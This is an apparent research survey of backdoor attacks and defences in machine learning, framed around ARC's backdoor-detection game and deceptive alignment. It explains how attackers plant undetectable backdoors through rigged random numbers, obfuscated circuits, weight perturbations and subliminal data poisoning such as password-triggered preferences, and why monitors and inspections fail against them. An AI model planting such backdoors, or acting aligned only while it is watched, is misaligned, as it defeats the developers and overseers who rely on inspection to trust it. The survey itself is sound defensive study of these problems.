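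A copy can also make an ordinary mistake. The proof uses a learning method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Its error rate here is at most 100/20,000, or 0.5 per cent. Extra copies don't remove this risk, because some inputs may be hard for all of them. Allowing for both problems, the defender loses at most 1 per cent of the time when the model is clean and about 2 per cent when it has a backdoor, so it wins about 98.5 per cent of the time overall.

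Larger samples would make the copies more accurate but also more likely to learn the backdoor. A sample of a million examples would contain, on average, about ten that the attacker had changed. No other strategy could do much better. The attacker can choose 100 inputs that the class shatters, give 99 of them a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, and give the last one the rest. If the trigger is one of the 99, changing the output there produces a function just as plausible as the original, so the defender can only guess. This limits any defender to about 99.95 per cent.

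The same strategy would beat the attacker in Theorem 5.5 if the defender had enough time. Suppose each of the attacker's circuits takes a million bits to describe. Then there are at most 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> circuits, so the VC dimension is at most a million, and 300 million examples per copy would let the defender win about 99 per cent of the time. But the 1994 method takes exponential time, and any fast substitute would have to predict a pseudorandom function from examples, which is infeasible without the key. Where a fast learning method exists, the defender can use it in the same vote, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

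The Alignment Research Center (ARC) puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. By the formula, a defender facing a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would need about 134 trillion examples for each copy to win 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC notes that such bounds are known to be weak for neural networks, which learn from far fewer examples in practice, so ordinary training might serve as a less demanding approximation.

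ARC also accepts that deceptive alignment probably meets the theorem's condition on ε. If a deceptive model and an aligned one disagreed much more often than the condition allows, ordinary training would expose the disagreements and correct them. But ARC's doubts about this defence still apply, because the defence relies on a random trigger and the copies may become deceptive too. If a deceptive model's trigger is the factorisation of RSA-2048, for example, the copies can't learn from any sample of training inputs how an aligned model would respond to it.

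More computation helps even less with static detection, because Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that is hidden even from inspectors with unlimited time.

### Sampling near the suspect model

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that does not retrain anything from scratch. The defender starts with a prior, which gives every function in the class a probability before the defender sees the suspect model. The defender then lowers each function's probability according to how often it disagrees with the suspect. In the proof, a function that disagrees on a fraction 10ε of the inputs has its weight divided by about 22,000. The defender draws one function at random from the resulting distribution and rejects if it disagrees with the suspect on the input in question. They compare this to squinting at the suspect model.

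The method works because, with the paper's settings, swapping *f* for *f*\* changes no function's probability by more than a factor of about 7.4. If a function drawn from around *f* would be wrong about the trigger one time in 1,000, one drawn from around *f*\* will be wrong at most about 7.4 times in 1,000. This holds even though the attacker designed *f*\* with the trigger in mind. The guarantee is weaker than that of Theorem 4.1 by only a logarithmic factor.

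Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising than voting for catching real backdoors. It needs only one draw, which the defender might approximate by adding random noise to the suspect model's weights. They also have some hope that it could catch strange behaviour already present in *f*, which would matter for deceptive alignment, where no clean original exists. But ARC's general worry about pushing models towards "normal" behaviour still applies, because models similar to a deceptive model may be deceptive too.

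### Simple models that expose the trigger

If the model is simple enough, a defender may be able to recognise a trigger from the way the model processes it. Christiano and colleagues prove this for small decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit the tree checks next, until the input reaches a leaf that gives the output. The depth of a leaf is the number of bits checked on the way to it. If all inputs are equally likely, one input in 2<sup>*k*</sup> reaches a given leaf at depth *k*.

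To change the output on very few inputs, an attacker needs a leaf that very few inputs reach, and such a leaf must be deep in the tree. The defender can therefore just count the questions the tree asks before an input reaches a leaf. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the defender wants to win 99 per cent of the time, and the attacker may change the output on fewer than one input in 10 billion. The defender then rejects any input that reaches a leaf after 17 or more questions.

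False alarms are rare. At most one input in 131,072 reaches any particular leaf that deep, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so a random input reaches one of them less than 1 per cent of the time.

To see why the defender catches triggers, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth *a* in the original tree and one at depth *b* in the backdoored tree. Any input that matches the trigger's answers to the questions on both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input too. At least one input in 2<sup>*a*+*b*</sup> matches in this way. The trees disagree on fewer than one input in 10 billion, so *a* + *b* must be at least 34, and at least one of the two depths must be 17 or more. A random trigger reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree less than 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise the deep leaf is in the backdoored tree, and the defender rejects.

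The defence in Theorem 6.1 uses no examples and takes about as long as running the decision tree once, which is much faster than any method that has to learn the tree. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence "mechanistic" because it exploits how a function computes its output.

Another example is closer to the attack in Theorem 5.5. It starts with 2<sup>*n*</sup> functions whose outputs are all random. Any two of them will almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot replace one with another without breaking the limit on ε. If each function is also allowed one exception, written openly as an input and its output, the attacker can plant a valid backdoor by making the trigger the exception. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples, but the defender can read the exception and check whether it matches the current input. The attacker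 in Theorem 5.5 also adds one exception to a random-looking function, but wins because obfuscation hides it.

ARC welcomes mechanistic defences. A deceptively aligned model must contain some mechanism for recognising whether it is in training, and a defence that detects this mechanism would not depend on the trigger being random. But ARC has very few examples of such defences. The proof for decision trees also requires all inputs to be equally likely, or at least the input bits to be independent, and text given to a language model meets neither condition.

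### Read's formula

Boolean formulas, which combine input bits using AND, OR and NOT, are a natural next step after decision trees. A defender might look at the pair of bits entering each gate and flag the input if any gate receives a pair that is very unlikely on a random input. Christiano and colleagues credit Thomas Read with an example of a backdoor that defeats this check.

The four-bit version starts with the formula *x*<sub>3</sub> AND *x*<sub>4</sub>. The backdoored formula is:

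((((*x*<sub>1</sub> OR (*x*<sub>4</sub> AND *x*<sub>2</sub>)) AND *x*<sub>2</sub>) OR (*x*<sub>4</sub> AND *x*<sub>3</sub>)) AND *x*<sub>3</sub>)

The two formulas agree on every input except 1110, where the original outputs 0 and the backdoored one outputs 1. The table shows, gate by gate, how the backdoored formula processes this trigger.

| Gate | Bits entering the gate on 1110 | Inputs, out of 16, that give the gate the same bits |
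|---|---|---|
| A = *x*<sub>4</sub> AND *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0, 1 | 4 |
| B = *x*<sub>1</sub> OR A | 1, 0 | 6 |
| C = B AND *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1, 1 | 6 |
| D = *x*<sub>4</sub> AND *x*<sub>3</sub> | 0, 1 | 4 |
| E = C OR D | 1, 0 | 4 |
| F = E AND *x*<sub>3</sub> | 1, 1 | 5 |

On the trigger, every gate receives a common combination, although the trigger is only one input in 16. In a larger formula with *n* bits, the trigger is one input in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, but every combination at every gate still occurs at least one-eighth of the time. Only the whole series of events is unusual, and a defender who checks gates separately never sees it.

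Rewriting the formula exposes the trigger. The four-bit version is equivalent to (*x*<sub>1</sub> AND *x*<sub>2</sub> AND *x*<sub>3</sub>) OR (*x*<sub>4</sub> AND *x*<sub>3</sub>), and the first bracket changes the output only on the trigger. In a 31-bit version, the corresponding bracket would be true for about one input in a billion. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might begin by rewriting them in a similar way. Theorem 5.5 implies that no efficient rewriting method can expose the trigger in every polynomial-size circuit, but formulas are a narrower class, and a good method for them may exist.

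### Averaging over nearby inputs

A defender can also try to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proposes doing this with randomized smoothing for backdoors that an attacker activates by changing an input slightly. The defender runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. A tiny change to the input then has little effect on the average, because the noisy copies are nearly the same with or without it.

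Their theorem applies to any model with outputs between −1 and 1, even one trained maliciously. If σ is the size of the noise, moving the input by one unit of distance changes the averaged output by at most 3.84/σ. With σ = 10, an attacker who moves an input by one unit can change the averaged output by at most 0.384. The defender has to estimate this average, and an estimate from 1,000 runs is within 0.1 of the true value about 98.7 per cent of the time.

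Smoothing makes the model somewhat less accurate. If the correct answer changes by at most *L* per unit of distance and the input consists of *d* numbers, smoothing adds at most 2*L*σ√*d* to the average error. For *d* = 100, *L* = 0.001 and σ = 10, the increase is at most 0.2. The bound requires the inputs to be spread evenly over some region, but a defender can measure the smoothed model's accuracy to see whether it is acceptable.

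Smoothing fails if the attacker can make larger changes than the defender expects. An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change, or use an error-correcting code so that the backdoor still works after the noise. An attacker targeting one particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on everything near it, so that the answers on all the noisy versions are wrong and their average is too. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees accuracy on average but not on every input.

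The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes smoothing as evidence that runtime defences can work against backdoors that static detection misses, if the model is smooth enough. ARC does not assume smoothness in its game. In deceptive alignment, there is little reason to expect the trigger to be a small change to the input, since moving a model from a simulation to the real world could change almost everything about its input.

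Another common way to clean a model is to fine-tune it briefly on good data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can block this completely by converting any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer. The new network gives the same outputs, but gradient descent cannot change its weights, whatever the loss function. A defender would notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

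Fine-tuning is also unreliable against less elaborate attacks. *TARE* (2026) tested the fine-tuning recipe from BackdoorBench, a benchmark of attacks and defences. After fine-tuning, the triggers worked 1.5 per cent of the time on the benchmark's own backdoored models, but 36.9 per cent of the time on models that the researchers had backdoored themselves. *TARE* attributes such differences to how intensively the model trained on poisoned examples, which a defender without a training record would not know.

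### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives defences that work even when the attacker chooses the input and corrupts everything around it. The paper compares this approach to handwashing, which removes unseen germs.

The idea comes from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, ignoring hundreds, and gets a random 15 per cent of sums wrong. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and has the program compute 37 + 60, which is 97, and 45 − 60, which is 85 when hundreds are ignored. The program then adds 97 and 85 to get 82, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking a majority vote makes an error very unlikely, even though nobody knows which sums the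 program gets wrong.

For a machine-learning model, the defence aims to make the repaired answers almost the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing one accurate model over another. The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with a modest number of test cases, but has to assume that the correct answers follow a certain kind of pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues cover three kinds of pattern.

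Any function of bits written as 1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of some of those bits, and it is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least some threshold in size. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and the suspect model is accurate enough that its weights differ from the true ones by at most 0.1. Products in the true function then have weights of at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and all others have weights of at most 0.1. A standard algorithm can find the products with large weights by querying the suspect model, and it gets the same list whatever the attacker did. The defender then estimates the weights of those products from trusted data, without using the suspect model.

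The cleaning method produces a completely clean model. It works for functions that depend on only a few input bits and for shallow decision trees. It can be much faster than training from scratch. For some of these functions with 1,000 input bits, a standard learning algorithm takes on the order of 10<sup>30</sup> steps, while the cleaning method runs in polynomial time.

When the correct answers are close to a linear function, the defender repairs one answer at a time. Suppose the true answer is 2*x* + 1, and the attacker has corrupted the model everywhere near *x* = 5. The defender queries the model at two random points, say 10 and 30, and gets 21 and 61. The straight line through these gives 11 at *x* = 5, which is correct. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results. When the input has many coordinates, the defender chooses two points that lie on a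 line with the input, but each point on its own is as random as an ordinary input, so the suspect model is probably right about both.

The same approach works for polynomials, with more points on each line. It needs no trusted data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of coordinates. But small errors in the suspect model grow as the defender extends the line. With 1,000 coordinates, the basic linear method guarantees an answer within 1 of the truth only if the suspect model is within 1/20,000 of the truth on most inputs. The loss of accuracy is much greater for polynomials.

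These defences reverse some of the assumptions in ARC's game:

| | ARC's game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the correct behaviour | the attacker | nature |
| Who chooses the input | chance | the attacker |
| What the defender sees of the model | all of it | only its outputs |
| Trusted examples of correct behaviour | none | needed by some methods |
| What the defender must do | recognise a trigger | give a good answer that the attacker cannot control |

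ARC's complaint about random triggers therefore does not apply here. But the approach does not easily extend to deceptive alignment, because nobody has shown that the right behaviour for a language model is close to a linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy function. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that every method of this kind is no faster than learning from scratch on at least some kinds of data. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

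It is also hard to define a clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a defender might accept as clean whatever an honest training algorithm would have produced. This makes sense if the danger is a dishonest supplier. But ARC worries that honest training might itself produce a deceptive model, in which case a perfect repair would restore that model.

### Whether ordinary training obfuscates

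The remaining argument is that the circuits in Theorem 5.5 are irrelevant because ordinary training does not produce them. Goldwasser and colleagues draw this distinction in their 2022 paper when they discuss a model built by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon. The model fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong, yet is indistinguishable from one that has learned properly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it is an obfuscated program and looks nothing like the output of a natural training algorithm.

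Some evidence suggests that trained networks are very different from cryptographically obfuscated ones. In Kaneko's experiments, training failed to install a rule that was cryptographically hard to learn, and gradient descent also fails on the parity problem. If trained networks are complicated but not cryptographically obfuscated, better tools for interpreting finished models might find the backdoors that current tools miss. Developers would then not need the training record.

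ARC replies that a trained network may still be informally obfuscated, meaning that it treats some rare inputs as exceptions and stores them in a form nobody can read. That would be a much weaker obstacle than the one in the theorem. Cryptographic obfuscation defeats every efficient method of inspection, including those not yet invented, while the opacity of today's networks shows only that existing methods have not been good enough. ARC therefore calls informal obfuscation a potential problem and does not claim that it is impossible to overcome.

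Complexity theory gives another reason to expect difficulty, even without obfuscation. Many interpretability researchers practise circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that is responsible for a certain behaviour. A network with 100 neurons has about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets of neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether any method can be much faster than trying every subset. They did this for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of most language models.

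One of their problems is to find a circuit below a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on a single input. They prove that this is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem remains intractable even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder still.

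The difference between one input and all inputs matters for backdoors because a circuit that matches the network on every input a researcher has tested may leave out the neurons that act only on the trigger. Adolfi and colleagues use the same distinction to explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit seems faithful to the network in tests but fails elsewhere. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a related problem, in which one method finds markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Some interpretability researchers accept the theoretical difficulty, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls circuit discovery computationally intractable in its naive form.

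Interpreting finished models may still be possible despite these results. Adolfi and colleagues identify the easier problem of finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, along with one neuron that the circuit needs. Researchers can solve it by removing neurons from the network one at a time until the behaviour breaks. The solution is the last working circuit and the neuron whose removal broke it. The circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, but it can still be useful for predicting or controlling the network. For single inputs, researchers can also translate the harder problem into a standard logic puzzle for which good software exists.

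The hardness results also concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it. They point to experiments in which existing methods gave inconsistent results or found circuits that did not behave like the network.

The results also do not clearly favour ARC. A defender does not need the smallest circuit to recognise a trigger, just as the defender of a decision tree needs only the depth of a leaf. ARC's explanations do not have to be minimal either, but if they were as hard to find as minimal circuits, ARC would face the same obstacle unless it could build them up during training.

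## Which parts of the training record a defender would need

ARC wants developers to use what they can observe about training. A developer might keep only the dataset, or might log every calculation, and each kind of record exposes different attacks. From least to most, a defender might have:

- the finished weights;
- the training data;
- the learning algorithm;
- the algorithm's random choices, such as the starting weights;
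- the weights at every step of training;
- the full computation of whoever built the model, including anything they prepared before training began.

### A backdoor that the weights reveal

One of the two kinds of backdoor in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, a secret key produces signatures and a public key lets anyone check them. The attacker adds a component to a finished classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier and outputs the answer the attacker wants; otherwise the classifier works as before.

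If one-way functions exist, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. A bank that tests such a model by sending it loan applications will therefore not detect the backdoor. A defender with the weights is much better off, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not hide the added component. It contains the public key, so a defender who finds it can check every input for a valid signature and reject any that has one.

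An attacker who edits the weights more subtly can hide the change. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to some of the weights of a trained image classifier and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the result from a copy with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether noisy data varies slightly more in one hidden direction. Theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem when the extra variation is small enough. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. The attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy by up to about 8.5 percentage points.

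### Weights and training data

Even with both the model and its training data, a defender may be unable to tell whether the model has learned anything beyond its training examples. In *Spoofing Generalization*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022) imagine a drug company that publishes the data from a large study and a model that recommends treatments. The model is right about every patient in the study. On new patients, it is either always right or right only half the time. If iO and a suitable signature scheme exist, the company can build the model so that no efficient inspector can tell which, even with all the data.

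The construction depends on inspectors having difficulty getting new test cases. Every valid input contains a signature that they can check but cannot produce, so they cannot make up new patients. If they could recruit new patients, they would only have to measure the model's accuracy on them.

### Rigged random numbers

The other backdoor in the 2022 paper matters more for ARC's proposal. In it, the attacker uses the right data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers.

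The attack applies to random Fourier features, a way of training a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a list of random numbers, **g**, drawn from a bell curve, and a random offset, *b*. Given an input **x**, the unit multiplies each number in **g** by the matching number in **x**, adds the products to get ⟨**g**, **x**⟩, and outputs cos(2π(⟨**g**, **x**⟩ + *b*)). Training leaves **g** and *b* fixed and adjusts only the weight on each unit's output. The classifier outputs yes if the weighted sum is positive and no if it is negative.

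The attacker chooses a secret list, **s**, and draws every **g** so that ⟨**g**, **s**⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. Adding **s** to any input then reverses the classifier's answer. Suppose ⟨**g**, **x**⟩ + *b* is 0.1 for some unit, which therefore outputs cos 36°, or about 0.81. If ⟨**g**, **s**⟩ is 3.5, adding **s** adds three and a half turns, which raises the total to 3.6 and changes the output to about −0.81. Every unit's output changes sign in this way, so the weighted sum does too.

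Anyone who knows **s** can confirm the backdoor by calculating ⟨**g**, **s**⟩ for a few units. The rigged numbers look like ordinary draws from a bell curve to anyone who doesn't know **s**. An efficient way to tell the difference would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

The attacker can make the change to the input small. With an input of a million numbers, **s** might alter only 100 of them. But the lattice problem that protects the secret would then have only about 100 dimensions, which would make it easier to solve.

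Goldwasser and colleagues state that the backdoor stays hidden from a defender who has the complete network and the training data, and even from one who also has the random numbers. After the attacker draws those numbers, the rest of training is honest and doesn't use **s**. If a detector could find the backdoor from a complete log of that training, including the weights at every step, a codebreaker could run honest training on numbers of unknown origin and give the log to the detector to learn whether someone had rigged them. The lattice assumption rules this out.

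Because the dataset is clean, no defence that relies on the data alone can catch this attack. Adding the weights, the algorithm and the random numbers does not help an efficient defender either. Knowing where the random numbers came from would help, since a log of the attacker's earlier computation would contain **s**.

The result covers only static detection in a simple type of network, and smoothing might still neutralise the backdoor at runtime. A defender who obtains a doctored input and its original can subtract one from the other to get **s**. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without **s** can efficiently find even stronger ways of fooling the network. Their own backdoor for deeper networks does not have this weakness. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) puts the original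 construction into code and runs statistical tests on the weights and outputs.

### Running the training again

A defender who has the data and the learning algorithm can train a fresh model. Its weights will differ from the supplied model's because the random choices in training differ, so a mismatch is not evidence of a backdoor. But if the data is clean, the defender can use the fresh model and discard the suspect one. Retraining takes as much compute as the original training, and it does not address deceptive alignment, where honest training is the suspected cause.

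A defender who also has the random choices used in training can repeat the original run and should get the same weights. If the weights don't match, somebody changed the model or lied about how it was made. Large runs on parallel hardware do not always repeat exactly, so in practice the defender would have to tolerate small differences.

A developer who keeps the data, the code and the random choices could "watch" training after it has finished by repeating the run. The repeated run produces the weights from each step again, so saving those weights adds no information in principle, but it means the defender doesn't have to repeat the run.

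| Attack | What the attacker does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | adds a component to a finished model | the weights |
| Choudhary and colleagues | alters the weights after training | repeating the run |
| Moitra and colleagues | writes an obfuscated program that fits the data | repeating the run, or new test cases |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | plants a backdoor, then obfuscates the network | repeating the run, including the obfuscation |
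| Christiano and colleagues, Theorem 5.5 | writes and obfuscates a circuit | the key, or a log of the puncturing |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | rigs the random numbers | a log of how the attacker drew them |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | rigs the random numbers | a log of how the attacker drew them |

### When the poison is in the data

An attacker who poisons the data leaves evidence in it, but the defender may not recognise the evidence. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the "cat" labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made a classifier trained on these pictures more likely to label it "cat". An attacker may not even need to change the data, because adding a tennis ball to a picture can make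 an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball".

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a trigger is just another feature of the data. Unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack, there is no fact about which features are backdoors. The researchers support this with examples rather than a proof. The difficulty doesn't depend on cryptography, however, and more computing power would not remove it. ARC's game avoids a similar problem by making the trigger random.

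Some existing defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, while others assume that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can design an attack that violates it. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which each additional example changes the model's answers most. They reason that a stronger natural feature would make a better backdoor than the planted one.

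To measure strength, a defender needs the learning algorithm as well as the data. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small image classifiers, each on a random part of a poisoned dataset, and estimated how each training example affected the classifiers' answers on the others. They then removed the examples that seemed to reinforce one another most and trained a new model. In one test, this raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 19.9 to 85.1 per cent. In all eight tests, the new model's accuracy on pictures with the trigger was within one percentage point of its accuracy on clean pictures.

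One of these tests nearly failed because the attacker had poisoned 5 per cent of the data, and even a random half contained more than enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor. Adding more changed nothing, so the trigger seemed to have no strength until the researchers trained on smaller parts of the data.

Nobody could train a large language model 100,000 times. The method would also fail to detect deceptive alignment if the trigger never appears in the training data.

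Some poisoned training data is hard to remove even when the defender knows how the attacker made it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the same subject, and a variant of the attack made them do so only after they were given a password.

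The attack survived all 11 of the data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tried. In one, a second model paraphrased every answer. In another, they trained a classifier on known examples of the poison, and it sorted answers into five types with about 30 per cent accuracy, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. The dataset contains only the answers, but a record of how they were written would have exposed the attack immediately, because it would have included the instructions given to the model that wrote them.

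This is compatible with Kaneko's theorem, because Kaneko's defender learns the trigger rule from labelled examples rather than filtering the data. A poisoned dataset pairs each trigger with the backdoored response, so it provides these labels if the response is easy to recognise. The answers in *Phantom Transfer* look ordinary, so they don't provide these labels.

One of Kaneko's experiments suggests how much such labels help. The backdoor fired only if an input contained every phrase in a set, and the sets ranged from one to ten phrases. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker had used. Another defender had no labels and used an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked just as well for one or two phrases, but took roughly three times as many examples for three to eight. For ten phrases, most attempts failed even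 with 10,000 examples.

### A developer's own record and a supplier's

Research on defences often separates defenders who train the model from those who receive it finished. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for example, considers one defender who controls the training data and algorithm, and another who has only the finished model's parameters.

ARC is mainly concerned with a developer that watches its own training, which can keep a complete record and has no reason to forge it. The developer also draws the random numbers, and an ordinary random-number generator is extremely unlikely to produce a rigged set by chance. The weak points are outside inputs, such as text from the web, answers written by other companies' models and, often, the starting model. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has a record of only the last part of the model's training.

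A buyer has to trust someone else's record of the training. Choudhary and colleagues note that anyone can publish a model on the repository Hugging Face, and those who download it have to judge it by its weights. A supplier could provide the genuine data, code and random numbers and still withhold the secret used to rig the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that suppliers could give cryptographic proof that they ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The buyer could prevent rigged random numbers by supplying the numbers or requiring proof that the supplier drew them properly. Several servers could also generate them together, with each committing to a number before seeing the others. The combined result is random as long as one server is honest.

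Producing these proofs takes considerably more work than the training itself. They also help only a buyer who knows exactly what training to order and needs someone else's computers to run it. If the supplier also chooses the data and designs the algorithm, the proof shows only that the supplier followed its own plan. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this harder case to future work.

### An obfuscated program in the training data

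Even a developer with a perfect record of how it trained a model could lack the information it needs. Suppose someone posts a program on the web that takes a 128-bit string and outputs one bit. The program is one of the two obfuscated circuits, *f* or *f*\*, from the proof of Theorem 5.5. A developer trains a model on this page and billions of others, and the model learns to run the program and use its output to make a decision. The developer has saved the page, the training algorithm, the random choices and the weights at every step, but it doesn't have the key, which the person who posted the program kept secret.

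The developer now has to decide whether a particular input is the trigger, and the record doesn't help. Training is efficient, so anyone who has the obfuscated program could train a model on it and produce the same kind of record without the key. If a detector could recognize the trigger with the help of the record, an inspector who had only the program could generate a record and use the detector to recognize the trigger too, which Theorem 5.5 shows is impossible.

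The attacker built the obfuscated circuit from a readable program and a key, and the model learned a copy. Because training did not have to find the circuit, Christiano's argument that a de-obfuscation is as easy to find as the circuit does not apply here.

The record does show that the decision depends on a program nobody can explain, and it shows which page the program came from. The developer could delete the page and retrain, or ignore any answer that relies on the program. In ARC's game, a defender with this policy would win only half the time, because it would reject *f* as well as *f*\*. In practice, the developer would lose only whatever the program was useful for.

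Such an attack would be difficult. Present methods produce extremely inefficient obfuscated programs, and the model would have to learn one without errors. Kaneko's theorem does not rule out the attack, because it does not cover training inputs designed around a key. But Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack has used such inputs to achieve cryptographic hardness.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges a version of this problem in the essay on its 2026 plan. The essay says developers must take the model apart carefully, because gradient descent has adjusted its weights to look good to people and quite possibly to fool them. They can study the data by ordinary sampling, because natural data was not produced to fool anyone. A footnote qualifies this with "Modulo fears of data poisoning." The obfuscated program is an extreme example of the poisoning that the footnote sets aside.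 ARC's hope of extracting everything a model learns from its training process therefore assumes that either nobody has planted such material in the data, or the developer can recognise it and do without it.

### ARC's proposed variants of the game

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center suggested four ways to change the backdoor detection game:

- The original function must be learned from a dataset. If the attacker may alter part of the dataset, the game becomes one of data poisoning.
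- The attacker may choose the trigger, but it must satisfy a formal condition that is expensive to check.
- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The defender can see the trace of the attacker's computation, as an analogy for watching training.

The dataset variant is the only one with closely related theorems. Christiano and colleagues adapted their voting defence from a 2022 proof by Hanneke and others about poisoned data, and Kaneko's 2026 theorem is about efficient defenders. However, Kaneko's defender learns from labelled triggers, which ARC's defender doesn't have. The rules of this variant would also have to specify who draws the random numbers, because the random-features attacker tampers only with those and not with the dataset or the algorithm.

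A condition that takes a lot of computation to check would replace the random trigger. The factors of RSA-2048 would not qualify, because anyone can check them by multiplication. A chess position from which White can force a win might qualify, since confirming the win could require an enormous search. There seem to be no published theorems about this variant.

Moitra and colleagues prove, without cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker with sufficiently more computing time than the inspector can build a model that fits only its training data but passes for an accurate one. If the inspector can take *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, for example, the attacker needs some higher fixed power of *n*. Their game is different from ARC's, but the result suggests that a limit on the attacker's computing time would have to be set relative to the defender's.

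The trace variant is closest to ARC's plan, and nobody seems to have proved anything substantial about it. Besides the problem of obfuscated programs brought in from elsewhere, it is unclear what the defender should see. If the trace shows the attacker turning *f* into *f*\*, the defender can win by noticing the change. Ordinary training involves no such change, because a deceptively aligned model would not start out robustly aligned and then be altered by somebody.

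## Whether explanations can keep pace with training

A developer with a complete training record would still have to turn it into an explanation, at a bearable cost. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC's success depends mainly on two bets:

- Every computational phenomenon has a good explanation.
- For neural networks, finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

He thinks it very likely that the explanations exist. He considers it a much riskier bet that anyone can find them cheaply.

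Christiano uses "phenomenon" to mean a surprising result of a well-defined computation. Examples would be simulated billiard balls gathering at one end of the table, or a search algorithm working 99 per cent of the time when it was expected to work 1 per cent of the time. He argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually analysed the process well enough to predict the result. Neural networks are the exception so far. For example, researchers can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves maths problems generated from a simple recipe, but they can't calculate that rate from the model's weights. Christiano thinks such a network is far more complex than a table of billiard balls but not fundamentally different.

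### The no-coincidence principle

Many mathematicians hold a similar belief about their own subject. They expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers traces this confidence to a no-coincidence principle, which holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π, there would have to be a reason, and there is no sign of one.

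The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit takes a string of 3*n* bits and returns a string of the same length. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them would. The chance that none did would be roughly 10<sup>−445</sup>. Yet none do when the circuit flips every bit, for the simple reason that this turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

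ARC conjectures that there is an efficient verifier, which receives a circuit and an advice string π, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some π of polynomial length makes the verifier accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes the verifier accept.

The verifier may wrongly accept a few circuits, so π is evidence for the property but doesn't prove it. The existence of a verifier that never made such mistakes would imply that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC first tried a simpler coincidence, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but a verifier could check that well enough by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without any explanation.

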